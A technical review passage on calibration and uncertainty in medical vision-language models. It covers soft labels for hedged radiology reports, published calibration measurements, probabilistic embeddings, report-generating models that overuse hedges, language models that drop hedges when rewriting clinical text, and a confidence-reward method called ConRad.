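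Outcomes could correct the scale. Suppose n patients with a given phrase and finding later had a CT scan, and k of them had the disease. A standard way to combine this with the number from the text, q₀, is

$$q=\frac{k+m\,q_0}{n+m}$$

where m is the number of patients that the text is worth as evidence. If q₀ is 0.42 and m is 20, and 6 of 30 patients had pneumonia, the label becomes 0.29. Rare phrases would stay close to the text-based number, and common ones would move towards the observed rate. The same formula could be applied to each radiologist separately, given enough reports. But patients who have a CT aren't typical, so the observed rates would need a correction of their own.

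### Soft labels in a contrastive loss

Lunguage++ and Rep-GLS don't use their probabilities in a contrastive loss, and none of the contrastive models in the previous sections uses such probabilities either. Ko and Park's soft targets come closest, but they depend on how similar two reports are, not on how likely a finding is. *Distribution-Based Masked Medical Vision-Language Model Using Structured Reports* (Gowda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents images and reports as probability distributions instead of single points. A wide distribution can express uncertainty, but it doesn't give the probability of a particular finding, such as pneumonia.

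A contrastive loss has no direct equivalent of a classifier's soft label, because each image's targets must add up to 1 over the reports in the batch. If an image's own report is its only correct match and a hedge lowers that target from 1 to 0.3, rescaling the targets to add up to 1 raises it back to 1.

Giving the hedged pair less weight in the loss doesn't help much either. With a weight of 0.3, the derivation for an ideal model gives the same result as before, except that the hedge's similarity to every image falls by the same amount, so the hedge would still match the same films best.

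One could instead spread the match over several texts according to their probabilities. Suppose a film's own report has a probability of 0.3 for pneumonia, and the batch also contains a denial (0) and a firm diagnosis (1). If the targets were the chance that two reports agree about the disease, the film would match the denial (0.7) better than its own report (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58). Using one minus the difference between the probabilities avoids this. The film's own report then gets 1, the denial 0.7 and the diagnosis 0.3, or 50%, 35% and 15% after rescaling. The hedged report would end up between the denial and the diagnosis, but its position would come partly from the probability scale instead of from the images. This could help with rare phrases, for which the model has few examples, but with common phrases it could replace a correct association with a wrong one.

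Another option is to keep the contrastive loss and add a second loss for each finding. The model would compare the image with a positive and a negative prompt, as in zero-shot classification, and cross-entropy would pull the resulting probability towards the soft label:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[(s^+-s^-)/\tau+\beta\right]}}$$

With β = 0, a label of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.07, the image's similarity to the negative prompt should be 0.059 higher than to the positive one. The offset β, learned separately for each finding, is included because the contrastive loss doesn't account for how common each sentence is. In the example of the thousand films, "no evidence of pneumonia" is 5.7 times as common as "pneumonia". Without an offset, the two losses would push the same film toward different similarities, and the offset might not remove this difference completely.

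Either approach needs probabilities for a large training set. Lunguage++ cost about 4.5 cents per hedged finding. At that rate, covering all of MIMIC-CXR would cost roughly $14,000 if its reports hedge as often as those in Lunguage. Rabaey and colleagues propose training a small local model on their comparisons to reduce the cost. Anyone who tries this should report AUC and also test the model's probabilities against CT scans or a panel of radiologists.

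## Measured confidence of medical contrastive models

Correcting a model's probabilities is useful only if they are wrong, and until recently few researchers had checked whether those of medical contrastive models were. Basu, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested two such models on chest X-rays with prompts of the form "A chest X ray image of [class] patient". BioMedCLIP was trained on 15 million images and captions from scientific articles, and MedCLIP on medical images and texts that did not have to be paired. Neither was trained on the test's labels. All figures are percentages, so an ECE of 29.49 is 0.2949 on the scale used earlier.

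| Images | Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA (pneumonia) | BioMedCLIP | 49.71 | 79.0 | 29.49 |
| RSNA (pneumonia) | MedCLIP | 47.60 | 34.0 | 14.05 |
| COVID | BioMedCLIP | 84.37 | 95.0 | 10.70 |
| COVID | MedCLIP | 78.77 | 50.0 | 28.67 |

On the RSNA images, BioMedCLIP was right half the time and 79% confident on average. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and it equals that difference when a model is overconfident at every confidence level, or underconfident at every one. Here the difference is 29.3 points and the ECE is 29.5, so BioMedCLIP was overconfident almost throughout.

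MedCLIP was underconfident, and seems to have split its confidence almost evenly among the classes on both sets of images. An even split gives 50% with two classes and 33% with three. MedCLIP's confidence on the RSNA images was 34%, so that test had at least three classes, since the larger of two probabilities is never below 50%. Its ECE mostly reflects its accuracy, and would be even higher if the model were more accurate.

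In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models and found the same flatness in MedCLIP, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP, which all gave probabilities of around 50%. MedCLIP and CheXzero still ranked images well, with mean AUCs of 0.83 and 0.78 over six findings.

Sourget and colleagues describe all six models as overconfident, while Basu and colleagues call MedCLIP underconfident. Both can be right. A confidence of 50% is too low for a prediction that is correct 79% of the time. But Sourget and colleagues were testing for pneumothorax, and 50% is too high as the probability of one because most patients don't have it.

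### What sets the confidence

The temperature may explain the flat probabilities. Sourget and colleagues describe applying a softmax to the image's similarities to two prompts, but don't mention a temperature. In the earlier example, similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 gave 57% at a temperature of 0.07 and 88% at 0.01. With no temperature, they give 50.5%. Even the most extreme similarities possible, 1 and −1, would give only 88%.

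At a temperature of 0.015, the same small difference would give a confidence of 79%, which is about MedCLIP's accuracy on the COVID images. The temperature alone can therefore make a model look underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident.

Prompt wording also matters. Sourget and colleagues paired prompts such as "Chest Pneumonia" with "Chest No Findings". With these prompts, BioViL had an AUC of 0.49 for pneumonia, no better than chance, while Boecking and Usuyama measured 0.83 with BioViL's standard prompts. The two tests used different images, so the prompts may not explain the whole drop. "No Findings" is a poor opposite for a single disease. An X-ray with an effusion but no pneumothorax fits neither "Chest Pneumothorax" nor "Chest No Findings", yet the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

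The frequency of the disease matters because a contrastive score treats the two prompts as equally common. Suppose a model has learned the ideal ratios for diseased and healthy films and gives a film a 79% probability of pneumonia, or odds of 3.8 to 1. That is correct in a ward where half the patients have pneumonia, but in a clinic where 10% have it, we divide the odds by nine, and the correct probability is 29%.

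### Calibration-aware prompt learning

Basu and colleagues propose a remedy called CalibPrompt. It keeps the class name in each prompt but replaces the other words with vectors that the model can adjust in training. Both encoders stay fixed, so training changes only about 0.1% of the model's parameters and needs only eight labelled images per class. The loss adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy:

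$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\bigl(w_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{SMAC}}+w_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{AS}}\bigr)$$

where λ, w₁ and w₂ are weights. SMAC stands for "smoothed accuracy and confidence matching":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SMAC}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left|\,\bar p_c-\left[(1-\alpha)f_c+\frac{\alpha(1-f_c)}{K-1}\right]\right|$$

K is the number of classes, p̄_c the average probability the model gives class c, f_c the share of images in class c, and α a smoothing factor. With two classes, α = 0.1 and 80% of the images in one class, the model's average probability for that class should be 74%.

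This term discourages a model from favouring one class overall, but it doesn't penalise individual errors. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and a model gives a 100% probability of pneumonia to 25 of those 50 and to 25 healthy patients, and 0% to everyone else. Its average probability is 50%, which matches the true rate, so the SMAC term is zero. But half of its predictions are wrong, and its ECE is 50 points. Only the cross-entropy term penalises these mistakes.

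The angular separation term is the average cosine similarity S between the text embeddings of different classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AS}}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\lt j}\cos(t_i,t_j)$$

where t_i and t_j are the text embeddings of classes i and j, and the sum counts each pair of classes once.

Basu and colleagues added it because they found that ordinary prompt tuning made the class embeddings more alike, and that calibration error was higher when the embeddings were more similar. The geometry doesn't explain this correlation, which may have another cause. An image's similarities to two prompts can differ by at most √(2 − 2S), where S is the cosine similarity between the prompts' embeddings. This limit rises from 0.45 when S is 0.9 to 1 when S is 0.5, so moving the prompts apart allows higher confidence.

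The table shows the results for BioMedCLIP.

| Method | RSNA accuracy | RSNA ECE | COVID accuracy | COVID ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, no training | 49.71 | 29.49 | 84.37 | 10.70 |
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 62.98 | 7.02 | 80.10 | 6.61 |
| With SMAC and angular separation | 58.75 | 4.23 | 74.88 | 4.04 |
| Label smoothing | 62.13 | 16.93 | 78.64 | 12.65 |

Ordinary prompt tuning brought most of the improvement, although Basu and colleagues argue that it generally harms calibration. Their two terms lowered the ECE by about another 3 points but also lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points. On the COVID images, an older method called MDCA had a lower ECE (1.13) and higher accuracy (78.39%).

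Label smoothing made calibration much worse than ordinary prompt tuning did. It softens all labels equally, regardless of which cases are uncertain, so this result isn't evidence against soft labels based on a report's wording.

CalibPrompt hardly changed MedCLIP's ECE, which went from 27.51 to 27.48 on the COVID images and stayed at 17.21 on the RSNA images. If MedCLIP's temperature keeps the probabilities flat, better prompts can't sharpen them much.

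### MVC-Bench

*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of calibration in these models, with 1,638 runs on eight models. Of those runs, 1,272 used photographs of the retina, 228 used microscope images of tissue, and only 138 used chest X-rays. The chest X-ray runs covered just BioMedCLIP and MedCLIP.

After prompt tuning with 16 images per class, BioMedCLIP had an average ECE of 7.78 on the X-rays, and MedCLIP had 23.97. When the researchers tuned the prompts on RSNA images and tested them on COVID images, BioMedCLIP's ECE was 9.00 and MedCLIP's was 29.03.

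Sharifdeen and colleagues conclude that medical models are generally better calibrated than general-purpose ones, though MedCLIP on X-rays is an exception. They suggest that BioMedCLIP benefits from its larger and more varied training data. The evidence for a general advantage is weak, since they tested no general-purpose model on X-rays. On the retina photographs, after ordinary prompt tuning, four versions of CLIP had an average ECE of 4.6, and four medical models had an average of 4.4.

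Calibration got much worse on images from a new source. Over the 12 combinations of model and image type, the average ECE after ordinary prompt tuning rose from 6.7 to 19.5. The best calibration method also changed. Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked the methods on familiar and on new images and compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The average over 30 comparisons was −0.06, and none showed significant agreement. So a hospital can't assume that the method that worked best on someone else's images will work best on its own images.

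Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues had found very effective, did poorly here. On familiar images, its average ECE was about 1.4 points higher than that of ordinary prompt tuning with no correction.

Sharifdeen and colleagues also propose a new loss term. It uses the margins m, the differences between the model's raw score for the correct class and its scores for the other classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCM}}=-\alpha\,\mu+\beta\,\sigma^2$$

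where μ is the average margin in a batch, σ² the variance of the margins, and α and β are positive weights. The term rewards large margins but penalises uneven ones. On familiar images it gave the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 combinations, although its advantage over ordinary prompt tuning wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). It lowered BioMedCLIP's ECE on X-rays from 7.78 to 5.71 and MedCLIP's from 23.97 to 20.03. But it raised the ECE of both tissue models, which were overconfident already. A method that increases confidence helps only models that have too little of it.

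### Other causes than hedging

We can't determine from any of these measurements how much hedged reports contribute to poor calibration. BioMedCLIP is the clearest case of overconfidence, but it learned from captions in scientific articles, so radiologists' hedges can hardly be the main reason. Sharifdeen and colleagues warn against attributing the errors on new images to any single cause, because the datasets differ in equipment, patients and disease frequency.

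Models can also be confident for the wrong reason. Sourget and colleagues compared pneumothorax cases with and without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Five of the six models did better when a drain was visible. A model that relies on drains could diagnose pneumothorax with high confidence in patients who are already being treated and miss it in those who still need treatment.

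If hedging distorts a model's probabilities, the distortion should differ between findings. One could test this by fitting a single temperature for all findings, then comparing the remaining calibration error for an often-hedged finding such as pneumonia with that for pneumothorax. The test would also need to correct for differences in disease frequency. None of these studies made this comparison.

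### Embeddings with a width

An ordinary embedding is a single point, so it has no obvious way to represent uncertainty. A probabilistic embedding represents each image or text as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a variance in every dimension. The mean takes the place of the single point, and the variance measures the spread around it. In principle, "possible pneumonia" could get a wider Gaussian than "pneumonia".

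Elallaf, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedProbCLIP*, trained a model of this kind on MIMIC-CXR. They define the distance between an image v and a text t as

$$d(v,t)=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{D}\left[\frac{(\mu_{v,k}-\mu_{t,k})^2}{\sigma_{v,k}^2+\sigma_{t,k}^2}+\log\bigl(\sigma_{v,k}^2+\sigma_{t,k}^2\bigr)\right]$$

where μ and σ² are the means and variances in each of the D dimensions. A large variance makes the gap between the means count for less, but the logarithm charges for it. The model turns the distance into a probability that the image and text match, 1/(1 + e^{ad − b}), where a and b are numbers it learns. (The published loss appears to have a sign error for wrong pairs. As printed, it would pull them together as well.)

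Elallaf and colleagues say that their distance follows PCME++, an earlier probabilistic model for photographs. But Chun, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-training*, give a different formula for the PCME++ distance, which simply adds the variances to the squared gap:

$$d(v,t)=\sum_{k=1}^{D}\left[(\mu_{v,k}-\mu_{t,k})^2+\sigma_{v,k}^2+\sigma_{t,k}^2\right]$$

In a one-dimensional example, an image and a narrow text each have a variance of 0.1, and a wide text has a variance of 0.9.

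| Gap between the means | MedProbCLIP, narrow text | MedProbCLIP, wide text | PCME++, narrow text | PCME++, wide text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.18 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 9.20 | 2.00 | 4.20 | 5.00 |

With MedProbCLIP's formula, the narrow text matches better when the image is close, and the wide text matches better once the gap exceeds about 0.63. One might want hedged text to behave this way, fitting no image perfectly but never being badly wrong. With the PCME++ formula, the wide text is 0.8 further away than the narrow one at every gap, so a large variance only makes a text a worse match for every image.

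In MedProbCLIP's formula, the average distance in one dimension between a text and its own images is ½(G/s + log s), where s is their combined variance and G is the average squared gap between them. This distance is lowest when s = G, so a text gets a large variance if the images it accompanies are scattered. The wrong pairs in each batch and a penalty that pulls every Gaussian towards a variance of 1 change this result somewhat.

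In the example of the thousand films, this would reflect doubt rather well. If diseased films sit at +1 and healthy ones at −1, the films described as "pneumonia" have a variance of 0.36 and those described as "no evidence of pneumonia" have a variance of 0.18. The films described as "cannot exclude pneumonia" have the highest variance, 0.84, because they are the most even mix of diseased and healthy.

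But a real embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and films differ in much more than pneumonia, so the total variance of a text combines the author's doubt with how little the text specifies. For example, "Portable chest X-ray" expresses no doubt but fits films that differ in almost every respect, while "Possible 4 mm nodule beside the pacemaker" is hedged but fits very few films.

### MedProbCLIP's results

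Elallaf and colleagues compared MedProbCLIP with CLIP, CXR-CLIP and PCME++, all retrained on the same data with the same encoders. The table shows how often each model ranked the correct report or image first in retrieval, the sum of eight such retrieval scores, and the mean zero-shot classification accuracy over 13 findings.

| Model | Correct report first (%) | Correct image first (%) | Sum of retrieval scores | Zero-shot accuracy (%) |
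|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14.28 | 14.22 | 346.32 | 65.19 |
| PCME++ | 12.48 | 11.80 | 327.54 | 54.56 |
| CXR-CLIP | 17.14 | 16.86 | 406.75 | 66.19 |
| MedProbCLIP | 21.02 | 19.96 | 438.62 | 71.01 |

MedProbCLIP and CXR-CLIP trained on two images and two report sections per study, while CLIP and PCME++ trained on one of each. The probabilistic model did worse with single inputs, where PCME++ scored 19 points below CLIP in the sum of retrieval scores, but better with double inputs, where MedProbCLIP scored 32 points above CXR-CLIP. Using Gaussians therefore didn't help by itself. PCME++ may also be a weak baseline, because Chun and colleagues found that its loss trained slowly or unstably on large datasets and failed to converge when used alone.

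The choice of distance seems to matter more than whether a model is probabilistic. In *ProbMED*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with several distances and used report text to search for the matching X-ray. The correct X-ray came first in 42.4% of searches with cosine similarity, 32.1% with the PCME++ distance and 44.5% with the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions overlap.

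If MedProbCLIP's variances helped it handle hedged reports, one might expect the largest gains on the findings radiologists hedge about most. The next table compares the zero-shot accuracy of MedProbCLIP and CXR-CLIP, the most similar model without Gaussians.

| Finding | Hedged share in Lunguage | CXR-CLIP | MedProbCLIP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 48.7% | 71.44 | 73.08 | +1.64 |
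| Atelectasis | 37.8% | 50.00 | 56.50 | +6.50 |
| Pulmonary edema | 16.5% | 81.64 | 79.86 | −1.78 |
| Consolidation | 15.9% | 47.22 | 72.92 | +25.70 |
| Pleural effusion | 13.8% | 59.26 | 86.61 | +27.35 |
| Cardiomegaly | 2.2% | 79.08 | 79.47 | +0.39 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.2% | 73.36 | 78.02 | +4.66 |

The gains don't follow the hedges. Pneumonia barely improved, and the two large gains are for findings with moderate rates of hedging.

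Elallaf and colleagues also report better calibration, but they measured how each model's error rate changed when it could skip the searches it was least confident about. They plotted the error rate against the share of searches the model answered. The area under this curve is small if the model makes few mistakes and is least confident about the ones it does make. MedProbCLIP had the smallest or second-smallest area in every comparison.

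This area depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving every score would not change it. It also favours accurate models. Even if confidence were unrelated to correctness, the area for finding the right report first would be 0.79 for MedProbCLIP and 0.83 for CXR-CLIP, because MedProbCLIP finds the right report more often. The paper gives no ECE, so we don't know whether MedProbCLIP's probabilities are any closer to the observed frequencies.

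### Variance and the author's doubt

Chun and colleagues studied what the variance of a text represents in ProLIP, a probabilistic model that they trained on internet images and captions. They summed each caption's variance over all dimensions and found that short, general captions had the highest totals. Among about three million captions, "film series" had the largest variance. When the same photograph had several captions, such as "bird" and "blue bird", the more general ones tended to have larger variances. Some long captions also had high variance, including a jumble of phrases about invoice templates that describes almost nothing in a picture.

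ProLIP's variance therefore measures roughly how many images a text could describe, not how much its writer doubted it. The word "bird" fits many images, but someone who writes it may be completely sure that the image shows a bird.

Part of this pattern comes from the training. Chun and colleagues observed that variances learned from matching alone were often counterintuitive, and that even a word as general as "photo" did not always get a large one. They therefore added an inclusion loss, based on the quantity

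$$H(Z_1\subset Z_2)=\log\int p_1(x)^2p_2(x)\,dx-\log\int p_1(x)\,p_2(x)^2\,dx$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the densities of two Gaussians Z₁ and Z₂. It is positive when Z₁ lies inside Z₂. For Gaussians with the same mean and variances of 0.1 and 0.9, it is +0.83 for the narrow one inside the wide one and −0.83 for the reverse. The loss trains each image to lie inside its caption, and each full caption to lie inside a copy with 75% of its words masked. A caption with less information is thus trained to be wider.

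If variance falls with text length, hedged statements in radiology reports could look more certain than firm ones. "Pneumonia" is one word, while "pneumonia cannot be entirely excluded" is five, so the hedged sentence would get the narrower Gaussian.

Gao and colleagues wrote 80 prompts for each disease and kept only those with the lowest variance. This raised the AUC from 0.830 to 0.856 on the RSNA images, but by 0.001 to 0.021 on three other sets of X-rays. They chose how many prompts to keep by what worked best on each dataset, which makes the gains look larger than they would be on new data. They don't report whether the discarded prompts were hedged, vague or just badly worded.

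None of these papers compares the variance of hedged and firm sentences, and no one else appears to have published such a test. One could use the 2,066 hedged findings to which Rabaey and colleagues assigned probabilities, since MedProbCLIP was trained on reports from the same database. If variance reflects doubt, it should be largest for findings near 50% and fall towards both ends, so "less likely" (17%) and "most likely" (84%) should have about the same variance. The test would need to compare sentences of the same length that name the same finding. It should also measure variance along the line from "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia", because the total variance includes hundreds of unrelated dimensions that could hide the effect of a hedge.

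### Restructured reports

Gowda and colleagues combined Gaussian embeddings with rewritten reports. Each rewritten report began with a definition of the disease and a description of its typical appearance on an X-ray, both written by GPT-4, followed by the original content reorganised into observations and verdicts. The model then learned to reconstruct hidden words and parts of the image, and to bring matching images and texts together. As described, the training uses no mismatched pairs, so it isn't contrastive in the strict sense.

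On a large public set of chest X-rays, the model's zero-shot AUC was 0.795 with the restructured reports and 0.700 with the originals. An earlier method that used only observations and verdicts scored 0.779, which suggests that reorganising the text contributes more to the gain than the definitions do.

The gain could have several causes, because the restructured reports are more uniform, contain more medical knowledge and may contain fewer hedges. A language model that has to fill in a "verdict" field might turn "may represent pneumonia" into "pneumonia". Opening the text with a definition of pneumonia could also strengthen the link between the image and the disease, even when the radiologist was unsure. Gowda and colleagues don't report how many hedges remained after the rewriting, and they didn't measure calibration.

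## Report-writing models that learn to hedge

A contrastive model's embeddings don't readily show what it has learned about hedges, but researchers can count the hedges in reports that a model writes. Chen and colleagues did so for UR²-MLLM, which drafts chest X-ray reports and re-examines parts of the image where its uncertainty is high. They found that it wrote some hedges several times as often as radiologists do. The model's predecessor, *CURV* (2025), was motivated by the complaint that report-writing models don't write "likely" or "possible".

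### Hedges tied to image regions

UR²-MLLM starts from a general image-and-text model with 3 billion parameters and goes through three training stages. In the first, it trains on 101,457 X-rays with boxes marking the regions that the radiologist hedged about. For each X-ray, the model has to list these regions and reproduce the hedged phrase that goes with each one.

The second stage uses 1,909 worked examples, each with observations, reasoning and a conclusion. Where a sentence in the reasoning matched one of the marked regions, a language model rewrote it to include a hedge from a list of twelve. The rewritten sentence is followed by a command to look at the region again, then a short summary that must also contain a hedge. If the language model failed twice to include a hedge, a program inserted "may".

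The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes four reports for the same X-ray, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Reports score higher when they follow the right format, agree with the findings in the radiologist's report, contain consistent reasoning, and revisit regions of the X-ray that fit the accompanying text. The program uses BioMedCLIP, a contrastive model, to check whether the text matches the chosen region better than it matches random regions of the same size.

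No part of the score measures whether a hedged finding is more doubtful than an unhedged one. CURV's reward did evaluate how the model expressed uncertainty.

### A habit amplified

Chen and colleagues counted hedges per thousand words in 200 test reports. The last column is for a model trained without the reward for revisits.

| Hedge | Radiologists | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Without the revisit reward |
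|---|---|---|---|---|
| appears | 2.03 | 4.34 | 8.11 | 6.65 |
| suggestive of | 0.49 | 2.17 | 4.74 | 2.77 |

Radiologists wrote "appears" about once every 490 words, and the final model wrote it about once every 120. The radiologists' most common hedge was "likely", at 2.69 per thousand words, but every version of the model hedged most often with "appears".

The supervised stage partly taught this habit directly. Both phrases are on the list of twelve, and both appear in the instructions to the language model that rewrote the examples. The first sample sentence in those instructions is "The cardiac silhouette appears enlarged", and another line requires "suggestive of" instead of "suggestive" alone.

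The comparison with radiologists may also be between two kinds of text. The model's output includes its reasoning, where the second stage put the hedges, while a radiologist's report contains only the results. Chen and colleagues don't state whether they included the reasoning in their count. If they did, some of the first increase may come from comparing text that includes reasoning with text that doesn't. The second increase is harder to explain this way, because both versions of the model write in the same format.

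Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the rate of "appears", although the score does not directly reward hedges. In the worked examples, a hedge comes just before each revisit, so rewarding revisits indirectly rewards hedging. The share of X-rays with a revisit also rose, from 25.5% to 51.6%. But the revisit reward explains only part of the change. Without it, the increase in "appears" was still about 60% as large (from 4.34 to 6.65), and the increase in "suggestive of" was about a quarter as large. The other rewards may have favoured reports that happened to contain these phrases.

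The reward for accurate findings could also let the model hedge without penalty. It compares labels extracted from the generated report with labels from the radiologist's, so it needs a rule for scoring phrases like "suggestive of pneumonia". *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) points out that counting a generated report's uncertain findings as non-positive is one possible rule, "not a neutral fact". If the reward counts them as positive instead, a hedged diagnosis earns as much as a firm one. Chen and colleagues don't specify which rule they used.

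### Where the added hedges fall

More hedging would be an improvement if the model hedged doubtful findings, but one of the examples the paper presents as a success is not encouraging. The radiologist's report describes a mildly enlarged heart and mild congestion. In its reasoning, the model wrote that mild cardiomegaly "may indicate an enlarged heart", which hedges the definition of cardiomegaly. It then wrote that a small mass on the left "appears to be consistent with a tumor", although the radiologist mentioned no mass. The generated report omits the mass and states without hedging that the heart is enlarged.

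The revisits are broader but less direct evidence, since training paired them with hedges. Chen and colleagues count 35% of 3,858 test studies as needing a revisit. After supervised training, the model revisited 25.6% of these and 25.5% of all studies, so its choices were no better than random. After reinforcement learning, it revisited 64.3% of the studies that needed it and 51.6% of all studies, which implies about 45% of those that didn't need it. This is better than chance but far from selective. However, another passage in the paper gives the overall share after reinforcement learning as 74.5%. If that is correct, the model revisited about 80% of the studies that didn't need it, and its choices were worse than random.

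Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how well the model placed its hedges in 50 outputs. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose from 2.38 after supervised training to 2.56 after reinforcement learning, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A score of 3 means some hedges are warranted and others misplaced. GPT-4o could compare each output with the radiologist's report but not with the X-ray.

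A finding-by-finding comparison would be more informative. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to match each finding in a generated report to the same finding in the radiologist's. It grades each match on ten attributes, including whether the report calls the finding definite, probable or possible. Applying this method to UR²-MLLM's reports could show how many of the added hedges are on findings the radiologist also hedged. Testing whether the hedges are right would require CT, to check whether findings that "appear" present are absent more often than those stated without a hedge.

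### Hedges that disappear in rewriting

Language models that rewrite existing medical text tend to make the opposite mistake. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports, and marked 9,184 findings with the words that express their certainty. They sorted these into five levels:

| Level | Typical wording |
|---|---|
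| Certainly absent | "no evidence of" |
| Probably present | "likely" |
| Possibly present | "possible", "cannot exclude" |
| Indeterminate | "unclear", "equivocal" |
| Not asserted | "rule out", "evaluate for" |

Three language models then summarised each text for another clinician or rewrote it in plain language for the patient. A second, guarded prompt told them not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones. The table covers only the findings that were still present in the rewritten text. With the plain prompt, these were between 33% and 55% of the original findings.

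| Model and task | Level kept, plain prompt | Level kept, guarded prompt | Made definite, plain prompt | Made definite, guarded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43.3% | 62.5% | 41.9% | 24.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for patients | 33.6% | 43.4% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 45.6% | 62.5% | 38.1% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for patients | 39.0% | 46.1% | 42.7% | 37.0% |
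| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 44.4% | 56.2% | 37.9% | 29.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, for patients | 37.8% | 47.7% | 42.8% | 34.4% |

With the plain prompt, the models kept the original certainty level less than half the time. They made about two in five findings definite and added doubt to no more than 2.3%. The loss of hedges doesn't seem to come from an inability to recognise them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini directly for the level of a finding, it was right 78.4% of the time, though it was much better at "certainly absent" than at "possibly present".

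The true rate of lost hedges may be lower. Du and colleagues used fixed lists of phrases to find the hedges in the original texts, and these lists include "might be" and "might represent" but not "might have". If they used the same lists on the rewritten texts, "you might have pneumonia" would count as definite. This would affect the versions for patients most. The levels are also coarse, so changing "cannot exclude pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia" counts as keeping the level, although the radiologists surveyed by Lakhani and colleagues considered the second phrase much stronger.

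A second study, using a different method, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five language models rewrite 800 sentences from MIMIC-CXR reports, half of them hedged, and a sixth model judge which version sounded more certain. Certainty changed in 12.5% to 38.3% of sentences, depending on the model and task. Across this and a similar test on scientific findings, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The changes also accumulated with repeated paraphrasing. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical examples after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

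This matters for contrastive training because some researchers, such as Ko and Park, and Gowda and colleagues, use language models to rewrite reports before training on them. In the example of the thousand films, 120 reports read "pneumonia" and 200 read "cannot exclude pneumonia". If rewriting turned 40% of the hedged reports, chosen at random, into "pneumonia", the share of films with that description that show the disease would fall from 90% to 66%. With the prompts "pneumonia" and "no evidence of pneumonia", an ideal model's score for a healthy film would rise from 0.09 to 0.26.

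### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can learn to state how likely its own text is to be right, instead of copying radiologists' hedges. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues train a model to do this with a method called ConRad. The model rates its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, either once after the full report or after every sentence.

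For a sentence, the reward is log p if the sentence is right and log(1 − p) if it is wrong, where p is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the logarithmic scoring rule. If the sentence has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is the negative of the cross-entropy loss for a soft label q. That loss is lowest at p = q, so the expected reward is highest when the model states the true probability. For a sentence with a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.61 at a stated confidence of 70%, −0.69 at 50% and −0.76 at 90%.

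Many simpler rewards would encourage the model to exaggerate its confidence. If it earned p for a right sentence and 1 − p for a wrong one, its expected reward for the same sentence would be 0.3 + 0.4p, and it would do best by always claiming 100%. The Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between confidence and outcome, avoids this problem, as the logarithmic rule does. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the Brier score to train language models.

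ConRad judges correctness with GREEN, a language model that compares the generated report with the radiologist's. A sentence counts as correct if the radiologist's report supports it. A whole report gets a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the expected score. Training adjusts only the confidence numbers and doesn't try to change the report, which probably also protects ConRad from a known weakness of GREEN. Corbière and colleagues cite a system trained to raise its GREEN score whose reports became up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition.

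### ConRad's results

ConRad started from MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. For whole reports, training lowered the ECE from 0.642 to 0.106 and raised the correlation between confidence and GREEN score from 0.136 to 0.431. Ordinary supervised training on the scores did less well, with an ECE of 0.206. Bani-Harouni and colleagues attribute this to supervised training treating "3" and "4" as unrelated words, whereas their reward gives partial credit for a near miss.

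The correlation is more impressive than the low ECE because it shows that ConRad's confidence distinguishes good reports from bad ones to some extent. A model that answered "3" for every report would not distinguish them, but it would still have an ECE of about 0.05, because the reports' average GREEN score was 0.252.

For single sentences, the ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report how many sentences remain above several confidence thresholds and what share of them the radiologist's report supports. Those results imply the following.

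| Stated confidence | Sentences | Supported by the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1,683 | 28% |
| 6–7 | 2,528 | 40% |
| 8–9 | 2,053 | 56% |
| 10 | 53 | 64% |

The ranking is useful, but the model is still overconfident, since only 56% of the sentences rated 8 or 9 were supported. The scoring rule rewards calibrated confidence the most, but training may stop well short of that optimum. Still, the untrained model gave full confidence to 1,379 sentences, and 45% of them were supported.

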